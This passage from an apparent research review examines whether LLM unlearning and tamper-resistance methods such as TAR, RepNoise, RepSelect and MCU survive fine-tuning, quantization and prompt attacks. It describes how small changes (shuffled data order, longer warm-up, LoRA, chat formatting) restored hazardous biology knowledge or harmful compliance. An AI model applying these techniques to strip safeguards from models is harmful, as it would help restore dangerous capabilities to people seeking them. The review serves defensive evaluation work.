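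The risk is therefore clearest at 4 bits, for models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO using a retain loss and a low learning rate. A careful developer would choose that loss and learning rate to protect utility. For hazardous biology, quantization has recovered a few points at most, far less than a short round of fine-tuning does. A developer who releases open weights can check the risk by running the same forgetting and utility tests on a 4-bit copy, since many users will run that version.

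## Do methods built to resist tampering hold up?

In most of the comparisons so far, brief fine-tuning undid much of the unlearning. Tamper-hardened methods try to prevent this by preparing the model during unlearning for later changes.

### Five ways to prepare for an attack

At each training step, latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a small change to a hidden layer's activations that brings the forgotten answers back. It then adjusts the weights so that the unlearning holds with that change in place.

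Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does something similar with the weights. If θ is the current weights and g is the gradient of the forget loss there, SAM minimises

forget loss at θ + δ, where δ = ρ · g / ‖g‖

This δ is approximately the step of length ρ that undoes the unlearning fastest. If the loss is low even after that step, the weights lie in a flat region, and a little fine-tuning should not move the model out of it.

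To prepare for later training on other tasks, NPO+IRM penalises the gradient that such a task would produce at the unlearned weights. If that gradient is close to zero, fine-tuning on the task should change the weights little.

Distillation discards most of the old weights instead of protecting them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee and colleagues partly re-initialise a copy of the unlearned model with random noise, then train it to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Knowledge that never shows up in those outputs should not pass to the copy. However, distilling into a freshly initialised model takes compute on the order of pretraining, according to *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026).

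The fifth method, TAR, simulates a fine-tuning attack inside the training loop.

Other groups have had mixed results with LAT and SAM. In Che and colleagues' suite, tampering recovered more from RMU+LAT than from plain RMU. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that SAM sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but often with a loss of utility.

### How TAR trains against an attacker

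Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with an ordinary unlearning step called Random Mapping. It resembles RMU, but each token in the vocabulary gets its own random direction, and the loss turns the activations towards that direction in every layer. Then they repeat the following loop 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The training data is biology from the forget set, or retain-set text followed by biology.
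2. At intervals along the way, measure how uncertain the copy is about the next token in held-out forget-set text, and compute the gradient that would make it more uncertain.
3. Discard the copy and apply the average of these gradients to the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, apply the gradient of a retain loss, which keeps the model's predictions and activations on harmless text in place.

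Step 3 is an approximation because computing the exact gradient would require tracing how each starting weight influenced all 64 steps of the attack. That would take far too much computation for a model with billions of weights.

TAR measures uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so H is at most log(128,256), or 11.76, which it reaches when the model assigns them all equal probability. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximise the attacker's loss directly. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. When they maximised entropy instead, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the attack.

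The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WMDP-Bio, in percent. The third column gives the average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to biology. λ is the weight on the entropy term, and the recovered shares are computed from the scores.

| | MMLU | No attack | Average after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
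| Original model | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 | |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 | 86% |
| LLMU | 65.5 | 29.9 | 61.3 | 77% |
| Random Mapping alone | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 79% |
| TAR, λ = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 26% |
| TAR, λ = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 17% |

The simulated attacks account for the gain, since Random Mapping without them was about as fragile as LLMU. Raising λ increased resistance but lowered the MMLU score by almost 8 points.

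TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks it had trained against. An early version was trained without simulated attacks that mixed retain-set and forget-set text, and attacks of that kind brought it to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added one to the training, the figure fell to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch specific weaknesses. It is also a reason to expect TAR to be less resistant to attacks left out of its training.

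### Small changes that defeated TAR and RepNoise

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether TAR and RepNoise resist tampering, using the models their developers had released. They mostly used kinds of fine-tuning that the developers said their methods could withstand. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR's developers had originally claimed that their method could resist up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

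| Change to the original test | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the training data and run the attack five times | At two learning rates, the best run made the model about as harmful as the attacked original | The best run exceeded 60% on WMDP-Bio in all three attacks |
| Use Hugging Face's standard training code | The attack succeeded more consistently | The attacks generally became more stable |
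| Raise the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30, then lower it gradually | Not tested | The attack recovered most of the accuracy consistently |
| Train on other data | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers | The biology retain set largely restored accuracy |
| Put the questions in chat format, without fine-tuning | Not tested | The first release scored above 45% instead of about 25% |

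The first row is the most worrying because the attacker changed only the order of the data. Two of the three original TAR attacks had appeared to fail completely, and the third had reached about 45%. An attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

Qi and colleagues also looked into why a slower start helped. When they fine-tuned the TAR model in the original way, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous and the loss shot up. They suspect the resulting updates wrecked the model. With a longer warm-up, which keeps those updates small, the loss fell smoothly. This fits what Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged: whenever TAR kept accuracy on hazardous subjects low after an attack, accuracy on other subjects was low too. TAR therefore seems to work partly by making the model break under careless fine-tuning, which a more careful attacker can avoid.

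LoRA fine-tuning also largely defeated TAR. Its developers already knew this, but their main table obscured it by averaging results across their original 28 attacks, only 2 of which used LoRA. Twenty of the 28 were variations on ordinary fine-tuning with the same biology texts. Adding near-copies of a failed attack improves such an average without making the model safer.

TAR also damaged the model more than its MMLU score showed. In Qi and colleagues' tests of the second release, the model's score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on GSM8K and from 54.7% to 21.1% on HumanEval, a coding test. The model often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. This release fixed the chat-format weakness but handled ordinary biology worse than the first.

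Tamirisa and colleagues then revised their paper, tracing the chat-format weakness to forget-set material accidentally included in the retain data. They also found that Hugging Face's data loader had been overriding their random seeds, so the test attacks had used only data orders already used in TAR's training. After fixing this, they confirmed that results at 1,000 steps varied with data order. They report that at 500 steps, resistance held across different orders for nearly all attacks.

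The revised paper therefore claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Its 26 attacks still don't include a 100-step warm-up, and its main table still shows an average. TAR does make an attack harder, since most methods in Che and colleagues' suite lost more than 25 points to a single update. But a determined attacker could easily run a few hundred steps on an eight-billion-parameter model.

### Nine attacks, each tuned to its target

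If such small changes matter, a fair test should let the attacker look for them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search with 40 trials to tune each attack against each model, for a total of 7,560 trials across nine attacks and 21 models. Six of the attacks fine-tune on harmful data, two fine-tune on harmless data, and one perturbs the model's internal representations.

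For each pair of model and attack, they kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that complies with everything but has lost its useful knowledge. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is.

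Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of them were hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR, LAT and RR. TAR did best of the five, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Attacks could lower MMLU-Pro by up to 10% of each model's own starting score, so an attacked TAR model only had to keep about 0.16.

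TamperBench measures whether a model refuses, and Hossain and colleagues state that they did not study methods meant to leave a model without certain knowledge. A score of 0.74 therefore does not measure how much WMDP knowledge an attack would recover. Restoring compliance should also be easier than restoring knowledge, because a model that refuses may still contain the answer.

A defence can work well against the attack its developers prepared for and do almost nothing against a stronger one. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Tuning sometimes helped a lot. Booster, for example, cut the weak attack's score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. But the full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82 against every version, tuned or untuned. TAR's history suggests that this also applies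 to unlearned knowledge.

### RepSelect and a fixed limit on damage

Two methods from 2026 try a different approach. Instead of rehearsing an attack, they try to make changes that fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse.

Sondej and colleagues first asked which directions in activation space unlearning changes. They ranked the directions by how much the activations vary along them on forget-set text. The directions with the most variation were mostly shared with harmless text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 50 accounted for 36% of the variance on the retain set and corresponded to common words and broad subject terms. Facts specific to the forget set lay in directions with less variation.

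Ordinary unlearning and fine-tuning attacks both concentrate their changes in the strong directions. Of the directions Sondej and colleagues analysed, the top 50 received 34% of a simulated attacker's changes and 33% to 41% of the changes made by four unlearning methods. Unlearning in these directions damages general ability and is quickly reversed by relearning.

RepSelect weakens those directions before it changes the model. It first fine-tunes a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set to draw the unwanted knowledge out, and collects the gradients for unlearning it in one pass. Each weight matrix's gradient is a sum of directions with strengths λᵢ. For the 512 strongest, RepSelect divides by λᵢ/λ_min twice, once for the matrix's inputs and once for its outputs, where λ_min is the smallest of the 512 strengths. The new strength is

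λ_min² / λᵢ

If λ_min is 1, a direction of strength 20 shrinks to 0.05 and one of strength 2 shrinks to 0.5. Of the 512 parts, the largest in the original gradient become the smallest. RepSelect then applies the result in one update and discards the adapter. Only about 6% of its changes fell in the top 50 directions.

The comparison with other methods allows unusually little damage to the model. Training stops once the model's predictions on 128 Wikipedia passages differ from the original model's by a KL divergence of more than 0.01. At that limit, text written by the original model becomes about 1% less probable per token on average. This keeps a method from appearing robust because it ruined the model, as NPO and TAR may have in earlier comparisons.

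Sondej and colleagues compared RepSelect with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL on three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) and five datasets, which covered hazardous biology, cybersecurity, famous people, abusive replies and flattery. They ran 30 tuning trials per method for each combination of model and dataset. Their main attack retrained the model for ten passes through related text. They tested the model on facts left out of that text, as Deeb and Roger did, and kept the result from the attack's most successful pass.

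The evaluation measured the probability that the model gives to each token of the forgotten answer. In all 15 combinations, the drop in this probability that remained after the attack was 4 to 40 times as large for RepSelect as for the best other method. MMLU stayed within 1 to 2% of the original. The table gives RepSelect's own results.

| Probability per answer token | No attack | Relearning | Adaptive attack |
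|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP-Bio | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, WMDP-Bio | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abusive replies | 0.128 | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, abusive replies | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.102 |

The adaptive attacker knew how RepSelect works and concentrated on the same weak directions. Because it recovered less than plain relearning, its result is only weak evidence that no attacker could exploit knowledge of the method. Putting five worked examples in the prompt also recovered almost nothing on WMDP-Bio. Sondej and colleagues include quantization and relearning on harmless data as supplementary tests.

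The "4 to 40 times" figure partly reflects how much each method had unlearned before the attack. On Llama with WMDP-Bio, NPO and RMU had hardly unlearned anything before they reached the damage limit, so an attack had little to reverse. The ratio there mainly shows that RepSelect unlearns more for the same damage. Abusive replies are a better test of robustness because other methods matched RepSelect before the attack, then lost nearly all of their effect. RepSelect's lasting drop on that dataset was only about 13% per token, but Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰).

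The forget set was also better matched to the test than it would usually be in practice. For WMDP-Bio, it consisted of short paraphrases of the facts behind 189 test questions, including those held out from the attacker. A developer who wants to remove a whole subject will rarely know exactly which facts someone will later ask about.

The tuning also favoured the defender. Sondej and colleagues tuned each method over 30 trials to minimise recovery under the relearning attack, and reported the average score of the ten best. RepSelect still led when they used the median trial instead. But the attacker could only choose the best of ten passes, whereas TamperBench's attackers had 40 trials to adapt to each model.

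### Unlearning in the minor components

Xiao and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis. In their simplified mathematical model of relearning, the share of a change that an attacker reverses along one direction is approximately

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. Suppose ten steps reverse 90% of the change in one direction. In another with a hundredth of the variance, ten steps would reverse only 2%, and reaching 90% would take 1,000. In Llama-3.1-8B, they likewise found that relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change in the strongest directions and much less in the weak ones, which they call minor components.

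Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the strongest directions from each activation before computing the forget loss. It can be added to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique by two of RepSelect's authors that filters gradients in a similar way.

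The next table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, before and after relearning. As in Deeb and Roger's tests, the attacker trained on 80% of the questions, and the scores come from the other 20%. The MMLU scores are for the models that unlearned biology. The recovered shares in brackets are computed from the accuracies.

| | MMLU | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | 57.6 |
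| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 → 49.8 (62%) | 28.7 → 54.6 (90%) |
| RMU + CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 → 47.6 (55%) | 28.0 → 50.5 (76%) |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 → 39.5 (23%) | 31.7 → 43.3 (45%) |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 → 58.8 (85%) | 27.3 → 55.8 (94%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 → 29.7 (18%) | 20.2 → 37.2 (45%) |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 → 26.4 (9%) | 25.9 → 31.6 (18%) |

The best combination ends with a biology score close to random guessing and keeps nearly all of the model's MMLU score. Very few methods applied after pretraining have come this close to withstanding a relearning attack while doing so little damage to the model's general performance.

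However, most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking comes from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered accuracy after relearning on biology only slightly, from MLP Breaking's 58.8% to 57.5%.

The starting accuracies also differ, which makes MCU's contribution look larger than it is. On cybersecurity, accuracy rose 17.0 points under attack with CIR alone and 5.7 points with both CIR and MCU. But the model with CIR alone started at 20.2%, below chance, and the one with both started at 25.9%, so after relearning they were only 5.6 points apart. The two models are better matched on damage, since both had a loss on Wikipedia text just 0.1% above the original model's.

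Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the choice of directions matters by removing the same number of middling or random ones. Biology accuracy after relearning was then 29.3% or 29.7%, about the same as without MCU, compared with 26.4% when they removed the strongest directions. MCU also reduced the rise in accuracy under attack on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They mainly tested relearning and left jailbreaks and quantization to future work.

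These results for RepSelect and MCU come from the teams that developed the methods, as TAR's good results did before Qi and colleagues reran the attacks. CIR has some outside support, because Xiao and colleagues tested it as a rival technique and found that it reduced recovery on all three of their datasets, but they weren't trying to break it. A harder test would give an independent attacker the released weights, many tuning trials and a free choice of training data.

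## Do the studies rank the methods in the same order?

The studies only partly agree on how the methods rank. Most groups chose their own list of methods and trained their own unlearned models, so their full rankings are not directly comparable. But several pairs of methods appear in two or more studies or settings, and each pair provides a small test of whether the order holds.

Each pair of percentages in the table is in the same order as the method names, and a lower percentage means that the attack recovered less. The percentages from Gupta, Rybak, Reisizadeh and their colleagues are attack success rates, and the others are accuracies on WMDP after the attack.

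| Comparison | Results | Same order? |
|---|---|---|
| NPO and RMU, in-domain fine-tuning | Łucki and colleagues, Zephyr-7B: 47 and 62. Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B: NPO lower; Qwen2.5-14B: 69 and 79 | Yes, NPO yields less |
| NPO and RMU, unrelated fine-tuning | Fan and colleagues, Llama-3-8B: NPO higher; Qwen2.5-14B: 53–70 and 32–36 | Yes, NPO yields more |
| DPO and NPO, in-domain fine-tuning | Łucki and colleagues, biology: 57 and 47; cybersecurity: 40 and 40. Fan and colleagues: DPO higher | Mostly, DPO yields more |
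| RMU+LAT and RMU | Che and colleagues, tampering: 64 and 57; prompts: 39 and 34. Fan and colleagues: no consistent gain | Yes, RMU+LAT is no better |
| TAR and RMU, tampering | Che and colleagues: 36 and 57. Tamirisa and colleagues: 35–40 and 65. Fan and colleagues: TAR lower | Yes, TAR yields less |
| ELM and other methods, prompts | Che and colleagues: largest recovered share of eight. Fan and colleagues: almost no resistance | Yes, ELM is weak |
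| NPO and RMU, prompts | Łucki and colleagues: 46 and 54. Fan and colleagues: NPO lower. Gupta and colleagues, TOFU: 73 and 84. Rybak and colleagues, TOFU: 36 and 16.5 | No |
| GradDiff and RMU, tampering | Che and colleagues, worst attack: 67 and 57. Fan and colleagues, relearning: GradDiff lower | No |
| GradDiff and NPO, repeated sampling on TOFU | Reisizadeh and colleagues: 84 and 75. Rybak and colleagues: 2 and 19 | No |
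| NPO and SimNPO, evolved prompts | Rybak and colleagues, WMDP-Bio: 60 and 33; TOFU: 36 and 60 | No |

ELM's weakness is among the best-supported results, because two groups found it using different prompt attacks. Part of this weakness was present before any attack, when the ELM model still wrote out a good deal of what it was supposed to have forgotten. In Fan and colleagues' test of written answers, ELM had an entailment score of 0.38, the highest of the twelve unlearned models, compared with 0.70 for the original model, 0.16 for RMU and 0.02 for NPO.

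Fan and colleagues offer an explanation for the RMU+LAT result, based on plots of how the forget loss changes as the weights move away from their values after unlearning. The loss surface was fairly smooth around the TAR model and irregular around the RMU+LAT model. They infer that training against perturbed activations protects a model only locally, and compare it to adversarial logit pairing, a defence for image classifiers whose robustness later researchers disputed.

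TAR is the most resistant method in these suites, but it is also one of the most damaging to the model's utility. On Che and colleagues' weighted utility average, the original model scores 0.65, GradDiff 0.28 and TAR 0.27. The order holds only for attacks of ordinary strength, since Qi and colleagues got TAR above 60% by running the same attacks more carefully.

NPO withstood in-domain fine-tuning better than RMU on three base models, in tests by two research groups, but those tests used multiple-choice questions. When Hu and colleagues graded written answers after relearning, NPO had regained 83% of its lost score and RMU only 9%, though RMU regained more once they reset the layer it had corrupted.

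### A rank correlation on five methods

Rybak and colleagues ran their prompt search, REBEL, on two benchmarks, and five methods appear in both. From most to least leaky, the orders are:

- WMDP-Bio: IDKNLL, IDKDPO, NPO, SimNPO, GradDiff
- TOFU: SimNPO, NPO, IDKDPO and IDKNLL (tied), GradDiff

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings match. Take every possible pair of methods, count the pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, subtract the pairs that come in opposite orders, and divide by the total. Five methods make ten pairs. Four agree, five disagree and one is a tie, so

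tau = (4 − 5) / 10 = −0.1

A value of 1 would mean identical rankings, −1 a complete reversal, and 0 no overall tendency either way.

All four agreements involve GradDiff, which comes last in both rankings. Every other pair reverses order between the rankings, apart from the tie. The agreement on SimNPO and GradDiff is also weak, because they were only two points apart on WMDP-Bio (33% and 31%), and that test had just 100 questions.

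Five methods are too few to prove much. They can be ranked in only 120 orders, so even if the two rankings were unrelated, a tau of at least 0.8 in either direction would occur 8% of the time. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be surprising. The tau of −0.1 is therefore compatible with no relationship or a moderate one in either direction, but it does show that nobody could have used this WMDP-Bio ranking to predict the TOFU ranking.

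Comparing the WMDP-Bio and TOFU results can't show why the rankings differ, because the two setups differ in several ways at once. The WMDP-Bio models have eight billion parameters, while the TOFU models have one billion. WMDP-Bio asks for a letter and TOFU asks for a written answer. The knowledge tested also comes from pretraining in WMDP-Bio and from recent fine-tuning in TOFU.

Comparing attacks on the same models is more helpful. Rybak and colleagues also attacked the models they tested with REBEL by sampling 1,000 answers without evolving the prompt. On WMDP-Bio, the rankings from sampling and REBEL agree on 14 of 15 pairs of methods, a Kendall's tau of 0.87. On TOFU, they agree on 19 of 21 pairs, and the other two are ties. Switching between these prompt attacks changed the ranking little, whereas changing the benchmark and models changed it substantially. However, the two attacks are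 similar, so we can infer little from this about how the ranking would change under fine-tuning or ablation.

### The same eight models, ranked twice

*OpenUnlearning* shows how much a ranking can change when only the scoring formula changes. It compares eight methods on TOFU, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and scores each from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility.

The privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model matches one retrained without the forgotten text under four membership inference attacks. These attacks use a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. An unlearned model fails if it still assigns the forgotten text an unusually high probability. It also fails if the probability is unusually low, because a model that had never seen the text would not make it so unlikely.

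*OpenUnlearning* combines the three scores using a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any score is low. The last column of the table is the harmonic mean of only forgetting and utility.

| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
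| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDKNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| IDKDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

When privacy is excluded, GradDiff moves from last place to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. Of the 28 pairs of methods, 19 reverse their order, 6 keep it and 3 were already tied. The two rankings have a Kendall's tau of −0.46, so they agree less than the rankings from REBEL's two benchmarks do, even though both rankings here use the same models.

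The right column depends on the purpose. Someone who has asked a company to delete their data wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data, and SimNPO's forgetting score of 0.32 is almost exactly the retrained model's. Someone worried about hazardous biology may not care whether an outsider can tell that the model has unlearned something, so GradDiff's 0.97 might look better to them, unless an attack brings the knowledge back.

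Neither column measures resistance to attack. *OpenUnlearning* includes relearning and quantization, but only to test the metrics. It also trained 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 without them, then checked how well each metric separated the two groups. The best metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how little of the true answer a model needs to be given before it completes the rest. On this metric, a model that had learned the facts outscored one that hadn't 92% of the time, compared with 79% for ordinary word overlap.

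### Where the disagreements come from

How strongly researchers apply each method may affect the rankings more than anything else. The clearest example is GradDiff on TOFU. Reisizadeh and colleagues and Rybak and colleagues both used the same GradDiff loss to make a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 authors, and both sampled many answers to each question. GradDiff leaked more than NPO in Reisizadeh and colleagues' study, but far less in Rybak and colleagues' study. Reisizadeh and colleagues' GradDiff model had barely unlearned, since it leaked almost as often as the original model on a single try. Rybak and colleagues' model answered a direct question with only quotation marks.

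Fan and colleagues traced this effect for RMU, SimNPO and DPO by varying one setting of each. RMU had the better trade-off as long as utility stayed reasonably high. SimNPO could achieve more forgetting, but it lost more utility. So RMU will tend to rank higher in studies that allow little loss of utility, and SimNPO in studies that put forgetting first.

The researchers then have to pick one version of each method to report, and this choice can change the order too. *OpenUnlearning* ran 27 tuning trials per method and kept the one with the best balance of forgetting and utility. It couldn't tune for privacy, because that requires a retrained model, which a real developer wouldn't have. Under this rule, GradDiff scores better for forgetting far more than a retrained model would, but the same excess lowers its place in the final ranking. Che and colleagues chose their checkpoints without regard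 to the attacks, which could also have affected their ranking.

The studies probably disagree about GradDiff and RMU partly because their training and attacks differed. Fan and colleagues trained each method on 500 examples (125 steps of four), while Che and colleagues used 1,600. Che and colleagues' figure also comes from the most successful of six kinds of tampering, so GradDiff can rank below RMU if it is weak against just one of them.

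The way of scoring an answer can reorder two methods without any change to the models. Feng and colleagues took the original Zephyr-7B and its RMU and NPO versions, and searched for the shortest string that would make each one give the right answer. They counted a success when the string was shorter than a set limit, and used three definitions of "giving the answer":

- If the right letter only had to beat the other three letters, both unlearned models did slightly worse than the original.
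- If it had to beat every other token in the vocabulary, both did much worse.
- If the model had to write out the answer, RMU did worse than the original on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to do *better*.

By the last definition, NPO had made the answers easier to extract. Another explanation is that a short string can more easily make a badly damaged model output particular words, whether or not the model retains the answer.

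The position of the correct answer can also affect a method's score. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that an unlearned model often produces near-identical gibberish for every question, with a strong bias towards option A. Moving the correct answers to position D raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76 to 100 because the model then got every question wrong, even though it had forgotten nothing more.

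Deeb and Roger provide the best evidence that the origin of the knowledge matters. Their attack defeated both GradDiff and RMU on facts from pretraining, but only RMU on birthdays newly taught to the model. GradDiff would therefore have ranked far ahead of RMU in a study that used only the birthdays, but about level with it in a study that used only pretrained facts.

The ranking can also change with the attack budget. In the 2024 suite, NPO led at one budget but not at another. When Rybak and colleagues sampled ten answers per WMDP-Bio question, NPO leaked on 32% of questions and IDKDPO on 31%. When they sampled a hundred, NPO leaked on 39% and IDKDPO on 51%.

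Budgets can also differ between two attacks in the same study. Fan and colleagues used 400 texts for in-domain relearning (100 steps of four texts each) and 8,000 for unrelated fine-tuning. The larger budget makes RMU's resistance to unrelated fine-tuning more impressive. But NPO's losses under unrelated fine-tuning also come from this much longer attack, and nobody has checked how NPO would do after 400 unrelated texts.

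The base model's effect on the ranking is the least understood. Only Fan and colleagues have repeated a comparison of methods on a second large model with the same attacks, and their result for NPO and RMU held. For other pairs of methods, studies that changed the base model nearly always also changed the training data, settings or test.

### A benchmark that ranks the attacks

In *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on Zephyr-7B but did not rank them. They tried to recover the unlearned biology and cybersecurity knowledge by quantizing the model and by fine-tuning it on ordinary web pages, the retain set or part of the forget set, and they drew conclusions only about these attacks.

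Fine-tuning generally recovered more than quantization, and fine-tuning on part of the forget set usually recovered the most. This matches the other comparisons, which rank attacks more consistently than unlearning methods. In nearly all of them, in-domain fine-tuning is the strongest attack or close to it. The exceptions are specific to one unlearning method. In the 2024 suite, for example, direction ablation beat five-example fine-tuning only on RMU.

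Qian and colleagues also found that every prompt attack they tried recovered more after they had fine-tuned the model on part of the forget set. Most test suites run each attack separately, so they may underestimate what combined attacks can recover. NPO+SAM resisted relearning on a few samples but lost much of its advantage as the number grew, so a ranking can also depend on how many samples the attacker uses.

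### The dispute over NPO

The most important disagreement is about what NPO's results mean. Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's lead over the other methods as a sign that it removes knowledge more deeply. They suggest gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from the weights, though they acknowledge that it damages the model more.

Fan and colleagues suggest instead that NPO may resist prompt searches because it damages the model's writing. They apply this explanation only to prompts, but the damage could also make a short round of fine-tuning less effective.

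The scores from Łucki and colleagues allow a partial test of whether general damage explains NPO's resistance to attack. Their DPO model is a better comparison for NPO than RMU is, because they trained it on the same kind of question as NPO and its MMLU score fell even further. If general damage were the whole explanation, DPO should have been at least as hard to attack as NPO.

| | NPO, WMDP-Bio | DPO, WMDP-Bio | NPO, MMLU | DPO, MMLU |
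|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.5 | 27.9 | 52.1 | 49.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 47.4 | 57.3 | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Direction ablation | 45.1 | 50.7 | 45.6 | 46.7 |
| Pruning | 40.4 | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

After each attack, the NPO and DPO models score within about two points of each other on MMLU, but DPO scores 6 to 10 points higher on WMDP-Bio, where the goal is a low score. So damage that MMLU can detect doesn't explain NPO's lead over DPO.

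However, MMLU misses a lot of damage, and NPO seems to do the kind it misses. Fan and colleagues looked at the scores behind one model's answers to WMDP questions. NPO had pushed the scores for the letters A to D down to similarly low values, far below those of the gibberish tokens the model would actually have written. RMU kept the scores closer to the original model's but changed the order of the options. An NPO model's choice among four letters it would not write is therefore poor evidence of how much hazardous knowledge remains.

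Other results are more direct evidence against deep removal. Training on a thousand examples of general biology fully reversed the NPO model's unlearning. On Qwen2.5-14B, training on film reviews restored 17 points and training on school mathematics restored 24, though neither contains any hazardous biology. In Lee, Kim and Jo's test of depth on TOFU, NPO scored slightly below RMU. When Sondej and colleagues allowed each method to do very little damage to the model, NPO unlearned almost no hazardous biology.

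On balance, NPO seems to hide knowledge by damaging the model more heavily rather than delete it. NPO is harder to undo than DPO at small budgets, and that difference still needs an explanation, but it doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

A few experiments could separate the two readings:

- Repair the NPO model's writing with harmless text that has nothing to do with biology, and test its writing and its WMDP score at each stage. If the knowledge is only hidden, it should come back as the writing does. If NPO removed it, the writing should recover alone.
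- Damage a second copy of the original model to the same degree by running NPO on some unrelated subject, so that its hazardous knowledge is still there. If a short attack gets just as little biology out of this copy, damage alone is enough to explain NPO's resistance.
- Run Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts on NPO, which they left out.
- Apply NPO to O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model and relearn it alongside their filtered one. If NPO really deletes knowledge, the two should relearn at about the same speed.
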